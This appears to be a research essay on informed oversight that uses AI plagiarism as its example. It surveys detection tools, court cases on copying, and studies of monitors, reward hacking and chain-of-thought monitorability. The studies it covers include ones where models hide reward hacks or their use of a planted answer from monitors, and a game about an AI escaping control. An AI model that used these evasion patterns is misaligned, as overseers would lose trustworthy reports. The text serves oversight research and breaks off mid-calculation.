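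The organisers also tried a less controlled set of 543 papers, for which a model had merged three sources in one step, with no selection for traces. They could not run the winning team's system on this set. Another team's system still placed 92.5% of the sources in its top 100, so retrieval did not collapse without the selection. However, the set contained more papers for which every system scored badly.

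Embeddings also have a mathematical limit. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) shows that if an embedding contains too few numbers, there are some groups of documents that no query can return together as its top results. The researchers tested this with a dataset of very simple queries, and leading embedding models failed on it. Detecting the copying in an essay that merges several obscure sources might require retrieving such a group.

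A practical tool can use embeddings to shortlist possible sources and then apply a stricter test. Gurioli and colleagues did this for computer code, using embeddings to pick 100 candidates and Winnowing to rank them. They tested it by renaming some of the variables in code fragments and searching for the sources among 100,000 pieces of code. For fragments of 60 tokens or more, the combination ranked the true source somewhat higher than Winnowing alone did. It also suits large libraries, because the time for the first step grows only slowly as documents are added.

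### Matching ideas

In Christiano's most extreme disguise, the agent takes only the ideas. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, tested detectors on something close to this. They had GPT-4o write a proposal from each of 480 research papers and told it to paraphrase skilfully enough to avoid detection. They tested the two steps in the formula for d separately. In one condition, a language model received the proposal together with its source and only had to recognise the copying. In others, it had to recall possible sources from memory or look for them through an academic search engine.

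Gupta and Pruthi also tested Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, and OpenScholar, a research tool that searches 45 million papers, on a sample of 36 proposals. They judged the automated detectors inadequate, even though the test was easier than a real case because each proposal had a single source.

One system for generating research ideas had its own plagiarism check. For each proposal, it collected up to 100 similar papers, narrowed them to ten and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to compare the proposal with each. The check removed only about 1% of the proposals, and human experts later traced some of the rest to existing papers.

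Many developers now ask a language model directly whether an idea is new instead of searching for a source. The model then has to judge whether any s in L contains the idea, largely from what it learned in training or can look up. A person needs a comprehensive review of earlier work to answer the same question, according to *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of 1,381 research ideas with expert judgements.

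Language models can disagree sharply with experts when they judge research questions. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) compared questions reconstructed from published papers with questions GPT-5.5 generated from the same background reading. Two experts, who didn't know which questions were which, and two language models judged how non-obvious the questions were in 50 pairs. One expert preferred the published question in 78% of the pairs and the other in 56%. One language model preferred GPT-5.5's question in 82% of the pairs and the other in 52%.

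The experts agreed with each other on only 60% of the pairs, so their verdicts are a rough standard. In explaining those verdicts, they described many generated questions as narrow and too closely tied to the background papers. Yet by embedding similarity, the published questions were closer to those papers than the generated ones were. An idea can depend heavily on a source without being especially similar to it by this measure, so a tool that shortlists sources by similarity may miss the source.

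Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, tested how stable such judgements are. They collected ideas from papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, keeping those whose originality most reviewers had praised and none had disputed. They paired each with an idea that should be less novel, either from a rejected paper or from a language model given only the general topic. Six language models judged which idea in each pair was more novel.

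Small changes in the question had large effects. One version said that conference reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not, while another just asked which idea was novel. On pairs that included an AI-generated idea, GPT-5.4 gave different answers to these two versions 56% of the time, and its accuracy differed by more than 50 percentage points. When the two answers differ, at least one must be wrong, so the disagreement shows that the model made mistakes even if the researchers were wrong about which idea was newer.

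Showing the judge earlier work can help, but the judge must still decide how much that work matters. When Sternlicht and colleagues gave judges five abstracts of related papers, some judges improved and others got worse. One judge had correctly called an idea novel for combining two concepts. After seeing one paper on each concept, it dismissed the idea as a combination of existing concepts.

A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also judged the abstracts, with unlimited web searches and a large reasoning budget. It scored 0.78 on an accuracy scale from 0 to 1. Claude Opus 4.6, an older model that saw only the five abstracts, scored 0.11 higher at a tenth of the cost. More intelligence and more searching did not help in this test, although newer models or better instructions might change the result.

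An overseer who reads a judge's reasons may still miss a bad verdict, because a persuasive explanation is weak evidence that the verdict is right. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) identifies a systematic mismatch between the reasons that language models write about an idea's novelty and the verdicts they then give.

These experiments test judgments of whether an idea is new, which is a broader question than whether an agent copied it. An idea can be stale without being copied from a specific source, and a judge that is poor at rating novelty might still recognise a copied argument when it sees the original. The experiments are more informative about an overseer that has found no source and must decide what to conclude from that.

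### An overseer with the agent's whole library

One reason for optimism is that the agent's sources are limited too. If it works from memory, it can copy only texts that were in its training data, and whoever trained it should have that data. The overseer can then search the training data instead of everything ever written. Liu and colleagues say that their method works for any language model whose provider has the full training data, and it takes 4.5 seconds, which is short enough to check every draft that matters. An agent that can browse the web has more to copy from, but the overseer could record the pages it opens.

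Copied wording is now much easier to detect. An overseer that combined exact search, a search tolerant of synonyms and a sentence-by-sentence search with embeddings would catch many copies that were practically undetectable when Christiano wrote in 2016. It would need no more than a few hours per essay, and the agent would have to disguise its source much more thoroughly. Some matches would still be false alarms. Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not show that the document caused the model's output, since many writers may have used the same phrase.

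Copied ideas are harder to detect than copied wording, even with a complete library of sources. Detection tools sort texts by their words or by the overall meaning of a passage, and a writer can change both and keep the argument. An idea may also have no single source. Gurioli and colleagues limited their study to exact copies and copies with renamed variables, because more heavily reworked code could come from one source or generalise over many, and they saw no way to define the correct source.

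Greiner-Petter and colleagues had the same difficulty in 2026 with their 543 less controlled papers. They had supplied the three articles that went into each paper, so they knew its sources. They still left the set out of their main evaluation because they could not tell whether some papers retained enough of those sources to count as plagiarism.

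## Is originality in the text or in how it was made?

The PAN organisers knew the sources of their papers but not whether every paper counted as plagiarism. An overseer may instead find an earlier essay that clearly matches the draft but not know whether the agent used it. "Copies" can mean that the draft resembles the earlier essay or that the agent used that essay to write it, and an overseer that rewards originality has to decide which it cares about.

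### Novelty and provenance

A work's novelty depends only on how it compares with prior art, which is everything already written or discovered (the library, L). Its provenance is how it was made, including what its maker drew on. Two identical drafts submitted on the same day are equally novel because L is the same for both, but their provenance can be completely different.

Suppose two critics each submit a page about the detective novel, and both pages match a page of the forgotten essay word for word. Neither page is new, but one critic copied theirs from the essay, while the other had never seen the essay and wrote the same words independently.

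Christiano's U(x, y) measures novelty and quality. It depends only on the task and the output, so it gives both pages the same value, and a user who wanted a new idea would be equally disappointed by either. Other users also care how the text was made. A teacher sets an essay so that the student will do the thinking, and a publisher wants to know whether it could lose a lawsuit over a book. To describe what they want, we would need U(x, y, h), where h is the history of how y was made. An overseer that sees only x and y may be unable to estimate this value well, even with excellent literary judgement.

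Now suppose the overseer can compare the draft with every text in L. It can then tell whether the draft is novel. If nothing in L resembles the draft, the overseer can also rule out any recognisable copying from L. But if it finds a match, it still doesn't know whether the agent copied, because coincidence and copying can produce the same words. Searching further may not help, because the answer depends on what the agent did.

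In Christiano's example, knowing how the essay was made helps the overseer mainly by making it easier to find the source that proves the essay is not new. But an agent may repeat the argument of a forgotten essay it never saw, so even a perfect record of honest work would not prove that the agent's essay was novel.

### How courts infer copying

Intellectual property law distinguishes novelty from independent creation. An invention must be new to be patented, and someone who later reinvents it without knowing of the original can still infringe the patent. Copyright depends on how a work was made. In *Granite Music Corp. v. United Artists Corp.* (1976), a federal appeals court explained that two people who independently produce the same work can each hold a copyright in it.

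Courts can seldom observe how someone made a work, so they have to infer it. *Arnstein v. Porter*, a 1946 appeals decision, separates whether the defendant copied from whether the copying went far enough to be improper. Unless the defendant admits to copying, courts rely on circumstantial evidence, which usually includes evidence that the defendant had access to the earlier work.

The Ninth Circuit's *17.17 Copying—Access and Substantial Similarity*, a model instruction for juries in the western United States, places the burden of proof on the person who claims infringement. That person can meet it by showing that the defendant probably had access to the work and that the two works are substantially similar. A companion instruction, the Ninth Circuit's *17.18 Copyright Infringement—Copying—Access Defined*, lists three ways to show access:

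- a chain of events that gave the defendant an opportunity to see or hear the work, such as a publisher who dealt with both parties;
- wide distribution of the work;
- a similarity so striking that the two works are very unlikely to have independent origins.

The last of these allows a jury to infer how a work was made from the work itself. The strength of that inference depends on how likely a coincidence is. Suppose 1% of essays are copies, and nine copies in ten closely match an earlier text. If an essay makes an unusual argument, the chance of such a match without copying might be 1 in 10,000. The probability that a matching essay is a copy is then

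(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.99.

If the argument is obvious, one original essay in five might match an earlier text just as closely. Changing the chance of such a match from 0.0001 to 0.2 reduces the probability of copying to about 4%.

This is why the defendants in *Granite Music* were allowed to present other songs containing the disputed four-note sequence. The songs showed that the sequence was common, which weakened the case that the composer had taken it from any particular song and supported his claim to have written his tune independently. If the question were novelty, the same evidence would count against him, because a passage is less novel the more earlier works contain it.

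In *Selle v. Gibb*, the similarity was much greater. Ronald Selle claimed that the Bee Gees had copied his song in "How Deep Is Your Love". According to the opinion archived at GW Law, one theme had 35 rhythmic impulses in Selle's song and 40 in the Bee Gees', and 30 of these were identical. In the last four bars, 14 notes matched in pitch. Selle's expert testified that the songs could not have been written independently, but he repeatedly declined to say that only copying could explain the similarities. Two songs can also resemble each other because both draw on an older one.

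The jury found for Selle, but the trial judge overturned the verdict, and an appeals court upheld his decision in 1984. The judge relied mainly on Selle's failure to show that the Bee Gees had access to his song. He held that without access the claim failed, no matter how similar the songs were. Selle had also failed to refute the Bee Gees' testimony about how they wrote theirs.

### Drafts as evidence of authorship

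A 2026 publishing dispute about AI use also depended on evidence about how a work was made. The literary agent Sara O'Keefe dropped the debut novelist Kathryn O'Connor Mertens after a publisher raised concerns that AI had generated some of the text of her novel, *Wild Horse Country*. Mertens denies this. In The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book*, she says she has drafts, handwritten notes and research to show that she wrote the novel herself.

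O'Keefe explained her decision in a letter to colleagues, which Kathleen Schmidt reproduced on Substack. Mertens had shown her eleven drafts and a notebook of character notes and plot plans. O'Keefe had also run portions of the novel through two AI detectors, and both classified them as human writing. The publisher then used a third detector, Pangram Pro, which flagged some of the text as AI-generated. Mertens told O'Keefe that she had used Grammarly for punctuation, grammar and formatting, but no language model for her prose. O'Keefe suspended all deals for the book.

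The manuscript could not settle the dispute, because the detectors disagreed about it. Their reliability is also disputed. In a To Vima article, a Simon & Schuster spokesperson defending a different novel said such tools had produced false positives, while Pangram's chief executive said several outside studies had validated Pangram's accuracy. The drafts and notebook are more direct evidence of how Mertens worked, but O'Keefe still felt unable to represent the book.

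In a copyright trial, Mertens's accusers would have had to prove their claim. A literary agent can withdraw from a book because of a doubt, which in practice leaves the author to prove how she wrote it. An overseer that finds a suspicious match can also put the burden of proof on either side. If it requires proof of copying, it will pass some copies, and if it requires proof of honest work, it will mark down some honest AI agents that cannot supply it.

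### Copying without knowing it

Even an honest author may not know where a work came from. The best-known legal example is George Harrison's "My Sweet Lord", first recorded in 1970, which closely resembles the Chiffons' 1962 recording "He's So Fine". Judge Owen (1976) compared the two songs in *Bright Tunes Music Corp. v. Harrisongs Music, Ltd*. "He's So Fine" repeats one short phrase four times and then a second phrase four times. "My Sweet Lord" repeats the first phrase four times and the second three times, followed by a passage about as long as the missing repetition. The songs have the same harmonies and the same extra note at the same point.

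Neither phrase was new, but Harrison's own expert said he had never come across another song that used them in this sequence. Harrison could also easily have heard the earlier song, which was one of the top hits in England for seven weeks in 1963.

Owen questioned Harrison at length about how he wrote the song. Harrison remembered trying out chords in Copenhagen while singing "Hallelujah" and "Hare Krishna", and later developing the song in a London studio with the musician Billy Preston. He could not say exactly when the crucial notes appeared, or whether he or Preston had thought of them. Owen concluded that neither man was conscious of using the earlier tune. He thought the combination of notes pleased Harrison because his subconscious knew it had already worked in another song.

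Owen still found Harrison liable, because copyright infringement does not have to be deliberate. An appeals court upheld this finding in *ABKCO Music Inc. v. Harrisongs Music, Ltd.* (Judge Pierce, 1983). The court in *Williams v. Gaye* (2018), a case about the song "Blurred Lines", likewise approved a jury instruction that infringement does not require guilty knowledge.

Nobody could observe Harrison's subconscious, so Owen had to infer what happened there from Harrison's access to the earlier song and the similarity between the two songs. The same evidence could sometimes fit a composer who heard a hit, forgot it, and later arrived at a similar tune by chance. *Ghosts in the Hit Machine*, a law article, calls independent creation an absolute defence but finds that the line between it and subconscious copying is still unclear after nearly a century of court decisions.

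Psychologists call unintentional plagiarism cryptomnesia, and they can study it in experiments where they know what each person has heard. In *Cryptomnesia*, Brown and Murphy (1989) had groups of four take turns naming members of a category, such as sports or musical instruments. Each person then tried to recall the items they had named and to add an equal number that nobody had named. They were told not to repeat other people's items at any stage, but about 3% to 9% of responses did, depending on the task. People most often repeated items from the person who had spoken just before them.

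Some of these repetitions may have been coincidences. A person who offers "hockey" as a new sport may have remembered it from the group, or may have thought of it independently and forgotten that someone had already said it. Coincidence is a weaker explanation when people claim to remember naming an item that someone else named.

Stark, Perfect and Newstead (2005), in *When Elaboration Leads to Appropriation*, used a more creative task: groups suggested unusual uses for everyday objects. Participants later thought of improvements to some of the ideas and pictured others. When they tried to recall their own ideas a week later, they were more likely to claim someone else's idea if they had worked on improving it. Picturing an idea did not have this effect. Disguising a source takes similar work to improving an idea, so a person who reworks someone else's argument may gradually come to believe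 it is their own.

These experiments used short answers, so we can't infer from their rates how often critics unknowingly reproduce whole arguments. But the experiments do show that someone can copy and sincerely deny it.

### What the agent has to know

Christiano wants a reward that leads the agent to maximise U to the best of its ability. What this requires of a neural network that reproduces text from its training data is unclear. A network that has learned to predict text may write out a passage from the forgotten essay simply because each word is likely to follow the words before it. It can do this without representing the passage as someone else's work.

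If an agent does its best as long as it never submits anything it internally represents as a copy, then an agent that keeps no track of its sources always meets the standard, even if every essay it submits is copied. No agent could be sure of meeting a standard that required every essay to be new, because even one that works honestly will sometimes repeat an argument it has never seen.

A better test is whether the agent could have written something original with the same data and computing power. If further training could teach it to recognise and replace drafts that reproduce a text it has learned, then an agent that submits a copy has fallen short of its ability, whether or not it represents the draft as copied. If no such training would work, the agent may have done its best, although the user still receives a copied essay.

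The developers could look for evidence of this ability by giving the agent the copied passage and seeing whether it continues with the next paragraph of the forgotten essay, which the draft left out. If it does, it has retained more of the source than it submitted. They could also train a copy of the agent to distinguish passages in its training data from similar passages outside it. Success would show that the agent can learn to recognise its sources, but failure would be weaker evidence that it can't, since a different training method might have worked.

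Under Christiano's later test for belief, an agent knows what it copied if its essay would have changed along with the source. This test would count some unwitting copiers as knowing, because an agent's output can depend on a text that the agent cannot identify. The test can also miss a source. If ten essays in the training data make the same argument, changing one of them may not change the agent's essay.

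Access, which decided *Selle v. Gibb*, is easier to establish for an AI system than for a person if the developers have kept its training data. If the forgotten essay is not in the data and the agent cannot browse the web, the agent cannot have copied it directly, though it might have learned the argument from a review that summarised the essay. If the essay is in the data, the agent had access to it, but also to every other text there. Proof of access then does little to distinguish a copy from a coincidence, and the overseer has to rely on how distinctive the similarity is.

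An overseer that rewards novelty can avoid part of this difficulty. Once it finds the forgotten essay, it can give the draft a low score without deciding whether the agent copied knowingly, unknowingly or not at all, because the draft has little value to the user in any of these cases. If coincidences are rare, this lowers an honest agent's average score only slightly. For example, if one honest draft in a thousand repeats an earlier essay, and the overseer finds every match and deducts 0.8 each time, the agent's average score falls by 0.0008.

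## How does this differ from an ordinary gap in ability?

An overseer may misjudge an agent's work because it lacks the skill to judge it, even with every relevant document in hand. This is a capability gap. For example, a student who has just learned algebra can't referee a research proof, however many textbooks are open. An overseer may also misjudge work because of a knowledge gap, where it has the skill but lacks a particular fact that the agent used. The plagiarism example shows a knowledge gap, since the overseer is highly skilled but has never come across the forgotten essay.

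Much of the research on supervising powerful AI is about capability gaps. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) use the term scalable oversight for the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. In their experiments, people who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than the assistant alone, and better than they did unaided. Such an assistant can make up for skills the overseer lacks, but it can help the overseer detect plagiarism of the forgotten essay only if it has information about the essay or can find it.

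### Three tests

Three questions help to tell the gaps apart:

1. Could the overseer do the task better than the agent?
2. Would the overseer judge correctly if someone handed it the missing fact?
3. Would more general ability correct the error at a feasible cost?

For a pure capability gap the answers are no, no and yes. For a pure knowledge gap they are yes, yes and no.

People who do a task well can usually judge it well, so it is natural to rely on the first question alone. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) reports the same tendency in language models, which marked other models' answers more accurately on questions they had answered correctly themselves. But an overseer that writes its own essay knows where the ideas came from, and it loses this advantage when it reads someone else's. Christiano made a similar point when asked whether an overseer could imagine that it had thought of the agent's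 action itself. An overseer that works out a sophisticated plan understands why it works, but may not understand an identical plan that someone hands to it.

The question about the missing fact assumes that such a fact exists. Saunders's proposal for punishing rarely detected cheating makes the same assumption, since it requires the designers to be able to describe a set of possible hints, at least one of which would expose whatever the agent concealed. The overseer also has to use the hint. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) tested AI judges that were given a reference answer to mark against, and found that they often failed to follow it when it was swapped for one that conflicted with what they had learned in training. A copied source is easier to accept than a bare reference answer, because the overseer can compare the source with the agent's text.

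Enough ability would eventually correct almost any error, so the third question has to include cost. Christiano has suggested that an overseer ten times as expensive as the agent is affordable if it scores fewer than a tenth of the agent's outputs. Oversight then costs less than the agent's own work. If the agent writes an essay for ten cents and an exhaustive search of the library costs $10,000, then by the same rule the overseer could afford that search for fewer than one essay in 100,000.

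### Six cases

| Case | Could the overseer do the task better? | Would the missing fact settle it? | Would more ability fix it at a feasible cost? | Could the agent prove its case? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A novice grades an expert's proof | No | Usually not | Yes | Yes, to a competent judge |
| A plagiarised analysis | Yes | Yes: the source | Partly, through better searching | It could prove copying, but not originality |
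| A partial Sudoku solution | Yes | Yes: the complete grid | Yes, unless the grid is very large | Yes, by showing the complete grid |
| A string that should equal a one-way function of a hidden input | Yes | Yes: the input | No | Yes, by revealing the input |
| A picture that may hide an encrypted message | Yes | Yes: the recipient's private key | No | It could prove that there is a message, but not that there is none |
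| An event the overseer never saw | Often | Yes: a reliable observation | No, unless it brings new observations | Only with evidence it could not have faked |

The novice's problem is the closest to a pure gap in ability, but being told a fact can sometimes help. If someone points out that line 14 of the proof divides by zero, the novice can confirm the mistake without following the rest. The expert can also rewrite a correct proof in steps small enough for a program such as Lean to check. The novice then only has to understand what the theorem says and trust the program.

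In Arbital's Sudoku case, the overseer receives part of a grid and has to decide whether anyone could fill in the rest. For an ordinary nine-by-nine puzzle, a computer can find out almost instantly by searching for a completion, so this is a serious difficulty only if the grid is much larger or the overseer has no time to search. For a grid of any size, the overseer can also refuse to give credit unless the agent shows the complete grid, which takes an honest agent no extra work because it has already solved the puzzle.

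A one-way function is easy to compute but extremely hard to reverse. Arbital's example uses SHA-256, a standard function that turns any input into a string of 256 bits. Call this function O, and suppose the user wants a string y that equals O(111x) for some 128-bit string x. The agent can choose an x and compute y in one step. An overseer that receives only y would have to try about 3.4 × 10^38 values of x to be sure that none produces y. At a billion billion tries per second, this would take about 11 trillion years. If the agent reveals x, the overseer can check y with one computation.

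A lazy agent could submit a random string and hope for the same score, but it would have no x to reveal, so the overseer can insist on a proof, as in the Sudoku case. A reply to the Arbital entry notes that it is easy to give agents an incentive to justify their answers in these two cases. Requiring a proof stops working if the user wants a string the function cannot produce, because an honest agent then has no short proof to offer, as in Christiano's oracle puzzle.

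The cat pictures that Taylor and colleagues describe raise the same problem, since an agent that hid no message in them can't prove it. The researchers call this example somewhat less plausible than plagiarism but use it because it shows the difficulty so clearly.

The unseen event differs from all the others because no amount of computation would settle it. Taylor and colleagues imagine training a system to put food in a room, with a camera, a scale and a person to confirm that the food is there. The system might produce an object that weighs as much as a sandwich and looks like one from where the camera and the person are. The overseer has every sensor reading, but they are the same whether or not the sandwich is real. It lacks an empirical fact, whereas an overseer with a complete library lacks only a logical fact about how the draft relates to that library. Taylor and colleagues treat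 the sandwich case as a separate research problem. They doubt that more elaborate sensors would keep up with highly capable systems, and would prefer a system whose goal is the food itself.

### A matter of degree?

Christiano allowed that an overseer much smarter than the agent might be able to catch the copying. On this reading, plagiarism is an ordinary gap in ability, and the only surprise is how large an advantage the overseer needs. The comparison with the cryptographic cases supports this. Adding one book to a library of 100 million adds one comparison to an exhaustive search, while adding one bit to the hidden input x doubles the overseer's search and adds almost no work for the agent.

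If the overseer's speed doubled every year, then after about 27 years it could search the whole library in the time that one comparison takes today. It would need 128 years to be able to try every possible x in the one-way function that quickly, and the agent could cancel that progress by making x twice as long.

A copied essay also keeps some trace of its source, unlike the output of a one-way function. An agent could try to make the search harder by merging several sources. There are about 1.7 × 10^23 ways to choose three documents from 100 million, too many to check. But if each source leaves its own trace, the overseer can search for each one separately. In the 2026 PAN task, the best team found many merged sources by searching with one sentence at a time.

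The other reading is that plagiarism is an example of a problem that a more capable overseer can't be relied on to fix. The cryptographic cases show that no fixed advantage, whether tenfold or a millionfold, guarantees correct scores on every task. A developer who wants a training method that works in general therefore can't just make the overseer stronger and assume that it is strong enough. The cryptographic cases may not be typical, since nobody needs an AI system to produce strings with hidden inputs and real work usually leaves more clues, but the developer would still need to know which kind of task the agent is doing.

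The first reading is more accurate for the plagiarism example, since a better search does catch more copies. In practice, the difference may matter less than it seems. Iterated amplification is meant to produce an overseer only modestly smarter than the agent, and such an overseer would still leave most of 100 million documents unsearched. If it were given the source, it could detect the copying with a single comparison.

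### Knowing everything the agent knows

In a later discussion of informed oversight, Christiano used "more capable" in a stronger sense, which requires the overseer to know every particular thing the agent knows. The referee who has never seen the forgotten essay doesn't meet this requirement, however good a critic they are. Christiano could therefore say that an overseer with greater general ability fails on plagiarism and still hope, without contradiction, that an overseer more capable in the stronger sense would be enough.

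The agent's extra knowledge may come from training as well as from work on a particular draft. Over a huge number of training examples, the agent learns patterns that help it predict what will succeed. The overseer can study the same examples, but Christiano saw no obvious guarantee that the overseer's methods would find every pattern the agent had found. Access to the agent's data therefore makes the problem look less hopeless but doesn't solve it.

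Christiano thought that the stronger condition requires the overseer to understand which facts the agent knows, but not everything the agent does. His example is linear regression, a standard method for fitting a line to data. A person who runs a regression could never have chosen the numbers so well by hand, but the resulting model probably contains no knowledge that the person lacks.

An overseer that doesn't meet the condition could be cautious and reward only what it understands. In the plagiarism example, it might give high scores only to essays whose originality it could confirm. But an agent that can foresee good results for reasons the overseer can't follow would then have no incentive to use that ability. Christiano worried that systems trained this way would lose out to systems trained with less caution.

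### Varying the overseer's ability

Experiments can vary the overseer's ability and its information separately. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, varied ability. They used up to 14 language models in four games, each with an overseer and an adversary trying to defeat it:

- In Mafia, five villagers talk and vote to identify a sixth player who is secretly eliminating them.
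- In Debate, a judge reads an argument between two models and decides which is right.
- In Backdoor Code, an overseer inspects a program in which the adversary may have hidden a fault.
- In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop an AI escaping from a fictional company, and another model narrates the results.

The researchers measured general ability with Elo ratings, originally a chess system, taken from a website where people vote on chatbots' answers. They also gave each model separate ratings as overseer and adversary in every game. If an overseer's rating in a game is G and the adversary's is H, its chance of winning is

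1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

A player has an even chance of winning against an equally rated opponent, and about one chance in eleven against an opponent rated 400 points higher. The researchers then fitted lines showing how the game ratings change with general ability, and estimated how often oversight would succeed against an adversary 400 points above the overseer in general ability.

| Game | Effect of a more able overseer | Effect of a more able adversary | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
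|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Large improvement | Smaller improvement | 13.5% |
| Debate | Improvement | Almost none | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Small improvement | Large improvement | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Improvement | Almost none | 9.4% |

The estimates allow for a chain of overseers, each checking a somewhat stronger model, wherever a chain would do better than a single step. They also extrapolate beyond the data, because the models' general ratings spanned only 274 points. The figure for Debate is barely above the 50% a judge would get by picking sides at random.

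Mafia is the game most like the plagiarism example. The villagers don't know who the Mafia player is, but the Mafia player does. More capable villagers still did better, presumably because players give themselves away in conversation. In Backdoor Code, everything the overseer needs is in the program, so the overseer's failures look more like a capability gap. Stronger adversaries succeeded more often in that game because they produced more working faults, but those faults were no more likely to escape detection than a weaker adversary's working faults.

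These results support the view that ability can narrow a knowledge gap when the work contains clues. They don't show how an overseer would do with the missing fact, because Engels and colleagues never gave it to one. In Debate, for example, the judge didn't see the article that some of the questions were about, and they didn't test a judge who did. The estimates are also for overseers weaker than the adversary, whereas Christiano assumes the overseer is smarter than the agent.

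Overall accuracy can be a misleading measure of an overseer's ability, according to *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026). Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing what the user wanted, as the copying agent does. The researchers trained models under monitors, which are overseers that flag bad behaviour. Some monitors were real AI systems. The researchers simulated the others by reversing a random share of the true labels, which made these monitors 90% or 70% accurate.

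The simulated monitors suppressed reward hacking at least as well as real monitors whose accuracy before training was the same or higher. With the 90% monitor, a model could expect a reward of 0.8 for hacking and about 1.25 for trying to solve the problem. It couldn't do better by looking for the monitor's mistakes, because they followed no pattern. An agent that copies from books its overseer has never seen can benefit every time, because the overseer's mistakes are systematic. The simulated monitors are only a research tool, because making one requires the true labels that a real overseer lacks.

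### Varying what the overseer can see

Many current language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. An overseer that reads it may learn facts that the answer doesn't reveal. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, compared the benefit of a stronger monitor with that of more informative reasoning.

Researchers trained three language models on three tasks with rewards that contradicted the instructions. One task set a word limit and rewarded answers that exceeded it. Another asked the model to compare two responses that people had rated equally, and rewarded it for preferring the one by Google's Gemini. The third asked for correct computer code and rewarded code that passed some of the tests but not all. The models learned to do what earned the reward, and did so in at least 59% of cases on the coding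 task and at least 93% on the others.

A monitor read the task and the model's reasoning, but not its answer, to detect whether the model was pursuing something other than the stated aim. It caught only 18% of the hacks on average. In their reasoning, models often discussed the instructions as if they meant to follow them. On the length task, for example, they reasoned about staying within the limit and then wrote up to three times as many words as it allowed.

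Yan and Hewitt then tried two improvements. One was to replace the weaker monitor, GPT-4.1 mini, with the stronger GPT-5.6 Luna, which raised two combined measures of detection and false alarms by 0.09 and 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the task with the hidden preference for Gemini, the stronger monitor caught no more hacks than the weaker one, because the reasoning rarely mentioned which model had written which response.

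The other improvement made the reasoning more informative. A language model described what the reward seemed to favour, based on a sample of outputs and their scores. The researchers put this description into half of the prompts during a new round of training, then trained the model to produce the resulting reasoning without the description. The same two measures rose by 0.24 and 0.42, and the detection rate rose from 18% to 85%. The change also caused more false alarms, including some about models that had learned the task correctly.

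Extra information therefore helped much more than a stronger monitor did. But the researchers compared only two monitors and withheld the answers from both. A monitor with access to the answers could have caught every violation of the word limit by counting words. The plagiarism example is harder in this respect, because the overseer has the whole essay and still lacks the fact it needs.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, give a mathematical reason why a stronger monitor may not help. They consider a monitor that reads the prompt, X, and the reasoning, Z, to detect some property, Y, of the output. Let δ be how much more accurate an ideal monitor becomes when it can read Z as well as X. They prove that

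δ ≤ √(2 × I(Y; Z | X)),

where I(Y; Z | X) measures how much Z reveals about Y beyond what X already reveals. If the reasoning reveals nothing more about the property, I is zero and even an ideal monitor gains nothing from reading it.

A real monitor may fail to use the useful information in an agent's reasoning. Anwar and colleagues divide this failure into an information gap, g, and an elicitation error, e. The information gap measures how badly the monitor predicts the agent's output from the agent's reasoning. The elicitation error measures how badly the monitor judges the output once it has that output. The real monitor's accuracy can fall short of the ideal monitor's by at most √(2(g + e)). With g = 0.02 and e = 0.06, the shortfall is at most 40 percentage points. Removing the information gap lowers this limit to about 35 points, and removing the elicitation error instead lowers it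 to 20.

More capacity and more computing time can reduce the elicitation error. Developers can reduce the information gap by choosing or training a monitor that predicts the agent better, and they can remove it entirely by using a copy of the agent as the monitor. The information gap is different from the knowledge gap in the plagiarism example. Whether an essay is new depends on the essay and the library, so an overseer that has the essay but can't find its source has an elicitation error in this scheme. Poor literary judgement is also an elicitation error, although it needs a different remedy from a missing source.

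In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) compared monitors that saw only a model's reasoning, only its answer, or both. On five of the eight tasks, the prompt included the correct answer, presented as the user's guess, and the monitor had to tell whether the model had relied on it. A correct answer looks the same whether the model worked it out or took it from the prompt, just as a plagiarized page can look the same as an original one.

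The monitor, Qwen3.8-27B, had about ten times as many parameters as the larger of the two main models it watched and 19 times as many as the smaller. It could still miss that a model had guessed when the model's reasoning didn't mention the guess. On the logic task, the researchers also tried GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol as monitors, and all three monitors gave the same verdict more than 90% of the time.

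The looped models in this study run each piece of text through the same layers several times, so they can do more work without writing it down. When the researchers told the smaller model to conceal its use of the guess and raised the number of passes from four to eight, the monitor's score fell from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic questions and from 40.8% to 23.6% on science questions. A score of 100% would mean that the monitor flagged at least as many correct answers as the guess must have produced. The score fell little or not at all on several other tasks. On the three tasks whose prompts added a condition the answer had to take into account, monitors that saw only the answers did significantly worse as the number of passes rose, while monitors that read the reasoning did about as well. Overall, looped models were no harder to monitor than ordinary models of similar size or depth.

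The monitor in Wang and colleagues' experiment had an advantage over Christiano's overseer because it knew which guess to look for. An overseer reading the reasoning behind a copied essay may not know that the forgotten essay it was copied from exists. It would have to recognise a borrowed argument from whatever the agent wrote about it.

More capable agents may also write less about their misconduct. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its reasoning, although most of the evidence comes from tests that instructed it to evade monitoring.

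## What does the reward teach an agent that can copy?

An overseer that can't find an essay's source in the library or in the agent's reasoning still has to score the essay. A small numerical example shows how these scores affect training.

### A payoff example

Suppose the overseer rates an essay's quality from 0 to 1 and multiplies the rating by the probability that the essay is original. It can't work out this probability for each essay, so it assumes 0.95 whenever it finds nothing wrong. The agent can write an honest essay of quality 0.6 or rework a forgotten essay of quality 0.9. The scores are:

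- honest essay: 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57;
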